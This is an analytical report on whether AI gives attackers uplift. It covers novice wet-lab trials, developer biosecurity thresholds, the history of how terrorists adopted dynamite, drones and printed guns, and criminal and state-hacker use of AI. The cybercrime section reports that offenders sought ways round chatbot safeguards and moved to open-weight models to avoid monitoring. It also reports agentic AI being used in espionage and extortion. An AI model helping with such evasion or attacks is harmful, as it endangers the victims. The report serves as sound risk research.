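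Brent and McKelvey drew part of their evidence from the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, and from scientists' earlier attempts to document how to produce viruses. From these examples, they identified elements of success in technical projects that a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three models about recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

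The bomb-maker is one person who succeeded, and he worked with chemicals instead of living cells. The conversations tested whether models could produce correct instructions, not whether a beginner could carry them out. The physicists in Collins's laser study also had correct but incomplete documents. But they couldn't get answers from a circuit diagram about how long a wire should be, whereas a novice can describe a failed experiment to a model and ask what to try next.

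Many laboratory biologists say that people do not learn manual skills from words. Those Olvera interviewed compared learning the work to an apprenticeship. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, however, argues that this barrier to learning is falling.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use the term “tacit knowledge” for skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes or keeping a sample sterile, in days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure correctly or to spot common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local equipment takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes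 years.

Jia and colleagues think the simplest misuse of biology would need only basic skills, so a would-be attacker's inexperience offers little protection. They note that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living organisms. Most of these students had teachers and a proper laboratory, so their numbers are better evidence that the skills are easy to teach than that someone could learn them alone. But Jia and colleagues also mention teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

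Some of this disagreement is about which weapon an attacker would choose. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that adapting a process to local equipment took three years at Stepnogorsk, and Jia and colleagues also count this among the skills that are slow to acquire. An attacker who chose a cruder weapon might never need that skill.

### Virology on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions. In early 2025 o3, then OpenAI's leading model, did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to a METR essay (2026) by one of the researchers behind the trial with 153 novices.

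Later models have scored higher than some of their predecessors, but not by a large margin. *Section 2* (2026), an outside summary of the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 40 to 57% for the models compared, with Mythos Preview at the top. These scores look low partly because each question can have several correct options, and the usual scoring gives no credit for finding only some.

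Scores from different developers are not always comparable either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 questions that need no images. It also warns that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 tasks in which an agent must interpret raw results from routine experiments. The test is closer to ordinary laboratory work than earlier ones, which used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication. Everyday work involves unclear images, conflicting observations and failed experiments. A model that could interpret such results would be more useful to someone with no colleague to ask, though the user would still have to produce them.

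Models do help beginners with computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models answered over 17% of questions correctly across several benchmarks, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that appears to be an odds ratio, since 17% is about three and a half times 5%. The largest difference was on a coding task, where the average score was 78% with a model and 17% without.

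The exception was a benchmark of long virology questions, on which novices scored 53% with a model and 58% without, a difference that chance could explain. In Anthropic's tests, models working alone scored at least 79% on long virology tasks, though these may not be the same questions. If they are similar, the novices, like the American doctors who used GPT-4, did much worse with a model than a model does alone.

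### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI would also help beginners do the physical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, their participants, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

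Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

The five tasks used harmless materials but resembled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble two DNA molecules, produce a harmless virus, and measure an amount of RNA. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, did not explain the equipment, and included irrelevant supplies in the inventory. Participants could try as many times as they liked but could not ask anyone for help, even online.

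The main outcome was success at all three central tasks, which were growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Only nine people managed this, four with AI and five without. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants.

Growing cells came closest, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding and 55.3% of the others. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested only for an improvement and did not correct for examining several tasks, so the P value of 0.025 may overstate the evidence that AI helped.

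Growing cells is a good test of whether written instructions can teach manual skill, because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the novices learned it from the internet alone, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. But written advice may not explain most of their success. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work.

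The AI group also got further with tasks they did not finish. The researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the end of the DNA assembly. This could matter for misuse, because someone with more than eight weeks might go on to finish. Still, between the second week and the last, AI users came to think the models were less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

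Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, explains why the main result is so imprecise. With only about 6% of participants completing all three tasks, one or two lucky people could swing it. Hong and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks, a step they had not planned before the trial:

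| Outcome | Success rate with AI, as a multiple of the rate without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three central tasks, estimated from all the data | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated from all the data | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The second estimate is higher than the first because it draws on tasks on which the AI group did better. The best guess is that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by about 40%, but the data are compatible with a slight reduction or more than a doubling.

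### Wrong answers at the desk

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the novices in the trial had failed before manual skill came into play, so the trial does not prove that they lacked it. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA assembly. Before starting it, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to combine and by which method, a problem they could solve entirely on a computer.

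The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as if most had failed in the practical work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. Going by each person's last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues' count gives a different picture:

| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number |
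|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Chose correctly but failed in the practical work | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 who did not succeed, 31 had made the wrong choice at the desk, and the models had often given them bad advice. Among the 29 who chose correctly, 41% succeeded, which Rodriguez and colleagues treat as the highest plausible rate for the practical step. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the practical work, and some of those who chose wrongly would have failed even with the right choice.

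These errors also help explain why forecasts of the trial were so wrong. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 85.5% of people with AI would manage the DNA assembly, but only about 16% did.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial with these models to find more uplift. That is reasonable for the choice of DNA, which depended on knowledge and calculation. It is less certain that the newer models would help people like the 17 who chose correctly and still failed.

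### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

A smaller trial gave a more encouraging result for AI, but it is too small to support much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task, which takes about three days, was to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get them to make a protein. Five participants had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

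Three of the five people with AI completed the experiment on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. Romero-Severson and colleagues report a total of three for the group without AI, but the successes they describe add up to two.

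An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, and a secret group might not have such an expert. With that help available, people without AI did fairly well, and Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to show much uplift from AI.

The trial is more useful for what the researchers saw people do. In early sessions they offered a version of ChatGPT that could speak and process video, expecting it to suit beginners, but people found it distracting and went back to text. The voice and video version also gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model gave better directions, but its answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future studies record how AI helps or misleads people at each step, because trials in real laboratories will usually be too small for statistical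 significance.

### Specialists and plans

Trials with specialists have mostly tested planning. In a virology trial that was part of Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote laboratory protocols with or without a model. According to *Section 2*, average scores ranged from 27% of the available marks without a model to 68% with Mythos Preview working as an agent.

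People assisted by Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols, down from 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6. A protocol with four critical failures would probably not work as written, but a specialist might notice and correct some of them at the bench, which a written trial can't measure.

In November 2026 the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 described an exercise in which teams of experts had 16 hours to work on demanding scientific problems (results quoted in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those produced with Opus 5.5, released two months earlier. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good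 at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

The time savings are the graders' opinions, and the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Even if the graders are right, AI helped people produce reports faster, and none of the reports described something that looked likely to work.

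### Where developers draw the line

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before they have results from a laboratory trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. It reaches CB-2 if it can in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

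Anthropic has treated several recent models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 placed that model below CB-2 because it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but doubted that exercises of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

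These decisions may seem to conflict with the trial of 153 novices. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The novices used models from the same series, among others, that summer and gained no significant benefit.

Being unable to rule out uplift is a much weaker claim than having measured it, but the trial did not rule it out either. A company that waited for clear laboratory proof would learn of the danger only after people had been using the model for months. The thresholds are therefore a reason for precaution, but they are not evidence of how soon a beginner could turn a model's advice into a working experiment, or whether most beginners ever could.

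### What a null result can show

The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a real one. A trial of this size and difficulty would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the three central tasks, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled the odds. Hong and colleagues' results are good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models on novices like these, but a smaller effect is still possible and could matter if many people tried.

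The most obvious change since the trial is in the models. Participants gained access to GPT-5 only in August and to Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. A laboratory trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, so by the time researchers publish it, people who want to misuse AI may have models several generations newer than those tested.

The trial's conditions also make its results hard to apply to an attacker. Participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to buy anything or hide their work, as a real attacker would. But they had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and were not allowed to study at home, while a determined person could take longer. Righetti thought AI would have to cut the learning period to between three and six months to help many more graduates succeed, but the trial lasted only two months.

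The participants were also new to the laboratory, and four hours of training did not make them expert users of AI. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph would often be the easiest way to show a model what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more successful at growing cells. There was also no clear evidence that people with more experience of AI or biology benefited more from the models. Hong and colleagues could examine these differences only for growing cells, because too few people completed the other tasks.

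As of mid-2026, nobody appears to have published a trial measuring how much AI helps experienced biologists at the bench. They might gain more than novices did, because they can recognise bad answers and ask precise questions, or they might gain little, because they already know most of what they could learn from the model. This gap in the evidence is serious because the most likely early attackers already have most of the necessary skills.

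A better trial could also show whether novices failed because the models lacked the capability or because people did not know how to use them. Researchers could repeat the same tasks with a mid-2025 model and a current one, and give half of each model's users several weeks of training in working with AI. If untrained users did much better with the current model, the older one had lacked something they needed. If training made a large difference with the older model, that model already had the capability and people had not known how to use it.

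A cheaper version of the experiment would use one model and have an experienced biologist type the questions while a novice did the physical work. The biologist would have to say nothing about technique, because otherwise the novice would also be learning from a human teacher. If the novice succeeded far more often than novices who typed their own questions, the problem had been asking the right questions and judging the answers. If the advice was correct and the novice still failed, the novice would be missing manual or visual skill.

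Each outcome would imply a different delay before misuse. If models lack a capability, a new release can give it to every user on the same day. Learning to question a model might take a person weeks or months, though the 2026 models handle poor questions better, which suggests that users will need less of that skill. Manual skill would take longest to learn without a teacher, but the novices in Hong and colleagues' study gained some of it within eight weeks.

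## How quickly violent groups took up earlier technologies

Researchers have dated when several earlier technologies appeared, when someone first tried to misuse them, and when misuse became common. These dates give some idea of how soon violent groups would choose to use AI. Laboratory trials don't measure this, because they test what people can do with AI when researchers ask them to try.

### Dynamite, drones and printed guns

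Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. The first notorious crime with it was an insurance fraud in December 1875, when a time bomb that a Canadian swindler had prepared for a steamship went off early on the docks at Bremerhaven, Germany, and killed about 81 people. The first well-known political attempt came in 1879, when Russian revolutionaries mined a railway line to kill the tsar, who was on a different train. Irish republicans began a bombing campaign in Britain in 1881 and carried out three dynamite attacks in London on a single day in May 1884. *The Era of Propaganda by the Deed* describes a wave of anarchist attacks across the Western world from the 1880s and stresses how closely people came to associate anarchism with dynamite.

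Attempts to misuse drones began before the modern consumer drone existed. In 1994 Aum Shinrikyo equipped a remote-controlled helicopter to spread sarin, but it crashed the second time members tried to use it, according to Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020), in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*. In 2011 US authorities arrested a man who planned to attack the Pentagon and the Capitol with model aircraft carrying explosives. Cheap quadcopters that almost anyone could fly became popular around 2014, and the Islamic State was filming from the air by the middle of the year. In October 2016 one of its drones killed two Kurdish fighters who had shot it down. At the programme's height the group reportedly carried out more than a hundred drone attacks in Iraq in one month, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology by terrorist actors*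 (2025).

Designs for printed guns were much easier to obtain than either of these. In May 2013 an American group released the files for the first gun made almost entirely on a 3D printer, and people downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. Within a week two British journalists had printed the parts and taken them onto an international train. Yet *Printing Terror* (2024) lists 35 cases worldwide of right-wing extremists seeking such guns, with none before 2017 and only two before 2020. It lists four in 2020, eight each in 2021 and 2022, and 11 in 2023.

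| Technology | When it became available | First known attempts at misuse | Regular use by violent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 1867 | 1875 for fraud, 1879 for politics | 1880s |
| Drones | Hobby aircraft before 1994, cheap quadcopters about 2014 | 1994 | 2016 to 2017 |
| 3D-printed guns | 2013 | 2017 | Frequent arrests from 2020, but hardly any attacks |

The length of the delay depends on where we start counting. The Islamic State's first known lethal drone came 22 years after Aum Shinrikyo's helicopter but about two years after the boom in quadcopters. The two years are probably the better guide to how fast an organised group moves once a product suits its needs, because the 22 years include a long wait for that product. For AI, one could likewise count from the first chatbot, the first model that did well on a test of dangerous capabilities, or the first model that a beginner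 could use to real effect.

Printed guns also show that interest in a technology may not lead to successful use. The first terrorist attack with printed gun parts was in Halle, Germany, in October 2019. The attacker, Stephan Balliet, had written that he wanted to prove that homemade weapons worked. He killed two people, but his guns jammed repeatedly, which probably saved many lives. Dass (2024), in *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, collected 165 cases of all kinds between 2013 and March 2024 and linked 15% of them to terrorism. The gun was fired in only one of the far-right cases, because the police stopped the others first.

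Interest in 3D-printed guns has continued. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (2025) counts plots in six countries, some of them at an advanced stage. Blick's *Un policier arrêté à Paris avec des armes imprimées en 3D* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a French court jailed a 35-year-old policeman before trial on suspicion of making weapons and preparing a terrorist act. But an analysis of early cases by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found that printing a gun still took considerable time and effort. Many of the suspects were also trying to make explosives, so printed guns added to older weapons rather than replacing them.

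### A bulletin board in 1984

Extremists have been much quicker to adopt new ways of communicating. In 1984 Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Texas, set up a network of computer bulletin boards, which users reached by telephone line, to share white supremacist material. Fewer than 10% of Americans owned a computer at the time, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. That is below the level of use at which Griliches counted hybrid corn as having arrived in a district. Beam's movement was sceptical, and he travelled the country with a home computer to persuade people.

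CREST treats Beam as an exception. It argues that most violent groups wait until a technology is cheap, proven and easy to use, but that a few pioneers adopt it early and gain an advantage that a counterterrorism agency could miss if it looked only at the typical group.

The Islamic State's supporters also took up generative AI early. Broekaert and Clarke, who monitor the group's online networks, report in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026) that supporters began using it to make propaganda images in or around 2023. In August of that year, nine months after ChatGPT's release, an unofficial outlet published advice on using it safely. The organisation itself was slower. Its branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan first gave supporters guidance on AI in June 2025, in a magazine article that called using it a religious duty. The branch soon withdrew that claim, reportedly after other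 jihadists ridiculed it.

Violent groups take up new technologies faster for propaganda than for weapons partly because failure is less dangerous. A poor image wastes an afternoon, while a bomb that doesn't work may get its maker arrested or killed. Propaganda also requires little besides a computer, so once a model can produce it, a supporter has little else to find or learn. But there is still little evidence that AI has won the Islamic State a larger audience or more recruits, so early adoption doesn't show when, or whether, a group benefits.

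### The makers do much of the adapting

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues describe four stages in what they call the technology adoption curve of violent non-state actors, meaning armed groups and individuals who don't act for a government. The curve tracks how successfully attackers use a technology, which an economist's adoption curve does not. In the first stage, a group tries something new and mostly fails. In the second, companies improve the product for their ordinary customers, which also helps the group, though it still suffers setbacks. In the third, the group makes a breakthrough and its success rate rises sharply. In the fourth, companies and governments develop countermeasures, and each side keeps adapting to the other.

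The other main example is social media. Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda preacher, posted sermons on YouTube but rarely talked with followers there and could not direct them from a distance. The Islamic State later used social media to guide individual attackers in other countries. The first of its online planners to become widely known contacted recruits on Twitter, where the authorities could notice his messages. The authorities arrested nearly all his recruits. His successors moved to encrypted apps, and in 2016 attacks they directed this way succeeded in Belgium and Germany. By then, social media companies had begun to remove the group's accounts more effectively, partly with AI.

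*Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, the study on which Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues based their article, points out that improvements meant for consumers also help violent groups. Drone makers made their products easy to fly without practice for customers who film weddings and landscapes, which removed a difficulty that had defeated Aum Shinrikyo. AI companies won't tailor their products to attackers the way breeders tailored corn to profitable districts, but when a company makes its model better at explaining a technical subject to a student, or at finishing a long task without help, attackers get the same improvement.

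Hobbyists can also make a technology more practical for attackers. Gun enthusiasts, most of them acting legally in the United States, have tested and shared more reliable designs for 3D-printed guns, and one designer wrote instructions specifically for people in countries with stricter gun laws. *Printing Terror* finds that these weapons have improved greatly since 2013.

It is less clear that the curve can predict anything. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues drew it from two cases that both ended in a breakthrough, and they give no typical length for each stage. They present early failures as part of learning, but they describe no link between the cult in Japan, the plotter in America and the Islamic State, so better machines may explain most of the progress. After the Halle attack, they warned against dismissing printed guns just because the attacker's had jammed. The designs then improved,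 as their second stage would suggest, but more than four years later Dass still had only one far-right case in which anyone had fired a printed gun. The breakthrough may be late, the police may have prevented it, or printed guns may offer too little advantage to produce one.

### Why most groups keep to guns and bombs

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains why most terrorist groups are conservative about weapons. Guns and bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and an attack with a gun or a vehicle already produces the fear and publicity a group wants. Experimenting with new weapons costs money, and each test gives the authorities another chance to notice. Few members are scientists or engineers who could get the most out of a new technology.

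Skilled members are also easy to lose. The Islamic State's engineers made its vehicle bombs steadily more lethal through trial and error, but the bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017 because so many of the engineers had been killed. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected the same to happen to nuclear weapons if experienced designers stopped work. Money does not solve the problem either. The Council of Europe notes that al-Qaeda recruited scientists and built laboratories in its long attempt to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but never carried out an attack with such weapons.

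The same technology can also spread quickly in one place and hardly at all in another, because groups seem to take up a technology when it solves a problem they actually have. The Council of Europe reported in August 2025 that terrorists had still not taken up drones for attacks in Europe, almost nine years after the Islamic State first killed with one. Most attackers in Europe act alone or in small cells and pay for their own attacks. For them a drone is expensive compared with a knife, and buying or testing one might alert the police. Printed guns did appeal to the far right in Europe, where Dass puts the price of an illegal gun at about £5,000 and of a printed one at a few hundred pounds at most. Jihadist groups in the Middle East and North Africa had no reason to print guns because they could buy ordinary weapons from smugglers.

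AI weakens some of these reasons for caution more than others. It can't make guns and bombs less effective, so a group that is satisfied with them has no new reason to try something exotic. But it could partly make up for a lack of skilled members, which CSIS considers one of its greatest benefits to terrorists. Its effect on secrecy is mixed. A plotter can ask a chatbot instead of another person, but the company may keep the conversation and report it. Broekaert and Clarke found Islamic State supporters recommending open-weight models to one another because nobody else sees what a user asks a model running on his own computer.

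### Help with ordinary attacks

If violent groups prefer familiar weapons, they may first use AI to become more skilled with them. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes this argument in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026). He thinks AI companies focus too much on the risk of weapons of mass destruction and too little on the risk that AI will help with planning, translation and technical advice for conventional attacks. Many terrorist attacks fail through incompetence or bad logistics, so even simple advice could make them deadlier.

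Brobst compares the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, with the far less deadly Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, and attributes the difference to better access to information. But he also mentions that the Oklahoma bombers had military training, and the Boston bombers had written instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine. The comparison therefore supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of know-how at least as well as it supports Brobst's.

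American police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The bombing came a little over two years after ChatGPT's release. Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned from both YouTube and ChatGPT. In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old whose conversations with ChatGPT included violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but they found no imminent plot.

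These cases show that suspects used chatbots but provide little evidence of uplift. The suspects might have found the same information with a search engine, as earlier bombers did, and none of the accounts compares the two. Broekaert and Clarke nevertheless think it almost certain that more attackers inspired by the Islamic State will ask chatbots for personal advice, and they suggest that chatbots may take over some of the work of the group's online planners. CSIS expects a modest rise in the competence of less skilled attackers, with effects "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both forecasts fit what groups did with earlier technologies. They also imply that the first harm from AI would be hard to see in the statistics, because it would consist of ordinary attacks that were slightly more effective than they would otherwise have been.

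### Missing cases and software

Researchers know mainly about attempts that succeeded or that the police discovered. Somebody may have tried to misuse a technology earlier, failed in private and given up, so the true first attempts may predate those in the table. Details can also take years to emerge. Australian police arrested a man with a 3D-printed gun in September 2021, but prosecutors did not publicly describe his white nationalist motive until May 2024. Broekaert and Clarke warn that the record of AI misuse is incomplete too, because governments never disclose many of the plots they stop.

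The number of cases partly reflects what the law forbids. Britain has nine of the 35 cases in *Printing Terror*, more than any other country, and its prosecutors readily charge extremists with terrorism offences just for possessing the files. In 12 of the 35 cases, the suspects had files but had not made a gun. Some of the rise since 2020 may therefore be due to police learning what to look for.

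A different bias makes adoption look more certain than it is. People write histories of dynamite and drones because violent groups did eventually use them, just as economists measure diffusion lags for inventions that caught on. Analysts have long expected terrorists to put explosives in self-driving cars, but this has not happened.

Dynamite, drones and printed guns are also physical objects, which somebody has to buy or make, test and hide. Software avoids much of this, and Beam's bulletin boards and the Islamic State's AI images suggest that violent groups can adopt it much sooner. But terrorists have not taken up all software quickly. Researchers still cannot confidently attribute a single destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, although President Obama warned in 2009 that a terrorist attack could come from a few keystrokes on a computer. Bitcoin, which also dates from 2009,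 seemed ideal for groups that move money across borders in secret. Canada was taking measures against its use to finance terrorism by 2014, but the Council of Europe found only a gradual increase in terrorism investigations involving such currencies, mostly in the three or four years before its report. The currencies fluctuated in value, recipients in some countries had trouble turning them into cash, and investigators learned to trace payments. One group stopped asking for them after governments prosecuted its donors. Ordinary criminals faced many of the same drawbacks but used them widely.

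## How quickly criminals and state hackers took up AI

Cybercrime is the closest thing to a direct test of how long misuse lags behind capability. An attacker needs no laboratory, often learns within minutes whether a method has worked, and can try again for almost nothing. Far more people are willing to steal money online than to plan a mass killing. Cybercriminals' forum posts are dated, and so are the reports that governments and AI companies publish about attacks.

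On this record, the lag was long and then ended quickly. Most offenders gained little from AI for about three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but a few groups were using it for serious attacks by the second half of 2025. From September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

### A hundred million forum posts

The best evidence on ordinary offenders comes from a database of over 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected from underground forums and chat channels. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "machine learning". They kept the 97,895 discussions that began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

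There were too many discussions to read them all, so a program sorted them by topic and two researchers read 3,203 closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 to cover the range of topics, and an AI model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about programming with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 others. The discussions the model picked were longer and more detailed than the rest, but on their own they would have been "wholly misleading", because programming was a small part of what forum members did with AI. A collection of striking AI crimes can mislead in the same way.

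By early 2023, sellers were advertising chatbots supposedly built for crime. Forum members asked for free access and speculated at length about the future of hacking, but hardly anyone described using these chatbots successfully. People who claimed to have developed one of the best-known products admitted in 2024 that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that users could get equal or better results elsewhere.

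Ordinary coding assistants were more useful, mainly to people who could already program. These programmers asked a model about error messages instead of searching the web, often for a legitimate day job. Beginners did not know what to ask for or which part of the code had failed. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory had similar trouble when working with DNA. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw or make malware meaningfully better.

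One reason is that criminals could already carry out attacks without much technical skill. In the 1980s hackers built their own tools. Later they sold tools to people who could not build them, and then they sold complete services, which let customers rent an attack without understanding how it worked. A beginner who already has a working script gains little from using a chatbot to write a worse one.

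AI spread faster through the business side of crime. Forum members used it to fill spam websites, run fake social media accounts and keep up conversations in romance scams. This did not necessarily make them much richer, because many of them were copying the same idea and other uses of AI were cutting their income. Google's AI summaries drew visitors away from the spam sites, so their owners had to produce more pages to earn the same money. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead.

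Harassment needed less skill and had a shorter lag. By the second quarter of 2023, someone on a forum was selling AI-generated fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each. Customers needed no technical knowledge, and one seller could serve many. Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

They also found that AI companies' safeguards had slowed offenders down. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways round the safeguards were hard to find and usually stopped working within about a week. Some turned to open-weight models, but those were slower and much less capable, and needed expensive hardware.

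### The first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later added data up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 discussions. The first sample averaged about 2,600 new discussions a month, and the added data imply an average of about 11,000. Talk of AI may have increased fourfold, but the database may also have grown, and the search words were broad.

Forum members began using AI seriously for programming in January, at about the same time as legitimate software companies. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced programs they had finished with AI's help, then found that nobody would buy them. AI agents mostly did dull administrative work. Skilled members now needed AI to keep up with one another, so it gave them little advantage.

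Many members also worried about losing their day jobs in software. Hughes and colleagues think such layoffs may be AI's largest effect on cybercrime, because they could push skilled programmers into it. Misuse would then come sooner, even if nobody learned anything from AI.

The University of Edinburgh's summary *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, published before the data for 2026 were added, gives the researchers' advice to industry as "don't panic yet". That was a fair reading of the forums, but anyone can join them, and the most capable criminals tend to work in closed groups. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that any real breakthrough should have produced tutorials and products for sale, as earlier ones did. This is a good argument about criminals who make their living by selling to other criminals, but it is of little use for judging a gang that wants to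 keep an advantage to itself, and it doesn't apply to hackers who work for a government.

### Early adopters

AI companies can see some attackers who don't appear on the forums, because those attackers use their models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money to keep it private. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude as an agent in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The group got into a few of them. According to Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic did not report any new technique; the group had automated common, freely available tools to reach more targets. Critics questioned the claim that AI had done about 90% of the work on its own, and pointed to how often it had failed.

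Despite those failures, the two cases show that somebody was using agents in real attacks about a year before the NCSC saw a general rise.

Google Threat Intelligence Group, the team that tracks hackers for Google, publishes a regular report called the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). In November 2025, the team reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI to be more productive and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in real operations. The next edition, in February 2026, was more restrained. The team wrote that hackers working for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia used AI to research targets, write deceptive messages and fix their code. One Chinese group consulted Gemini, Google's model, several days a week. But Google had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" among state hackers and no evidence of autonomous agents in real attacks.

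Anthropic had already reported such an attack. Google sees misuse of Gemini and the break-ins its own investigators handle, while Anthropic sees misuse of Claude. When one company has not seen a kind of attack, attackers may be using another company's model, or an open-weight model that no company can monitor.

The reports became more alarming during 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a shift to "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers. Larsen (2026), a member of the team, wrote in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that the group had for the first time identified a criminal using a previously unknown software flaw with code that Google believed AI had helped to write. In early September, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* that advanced attackers were starting to build agents into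 their operations.

### Ready-made agents

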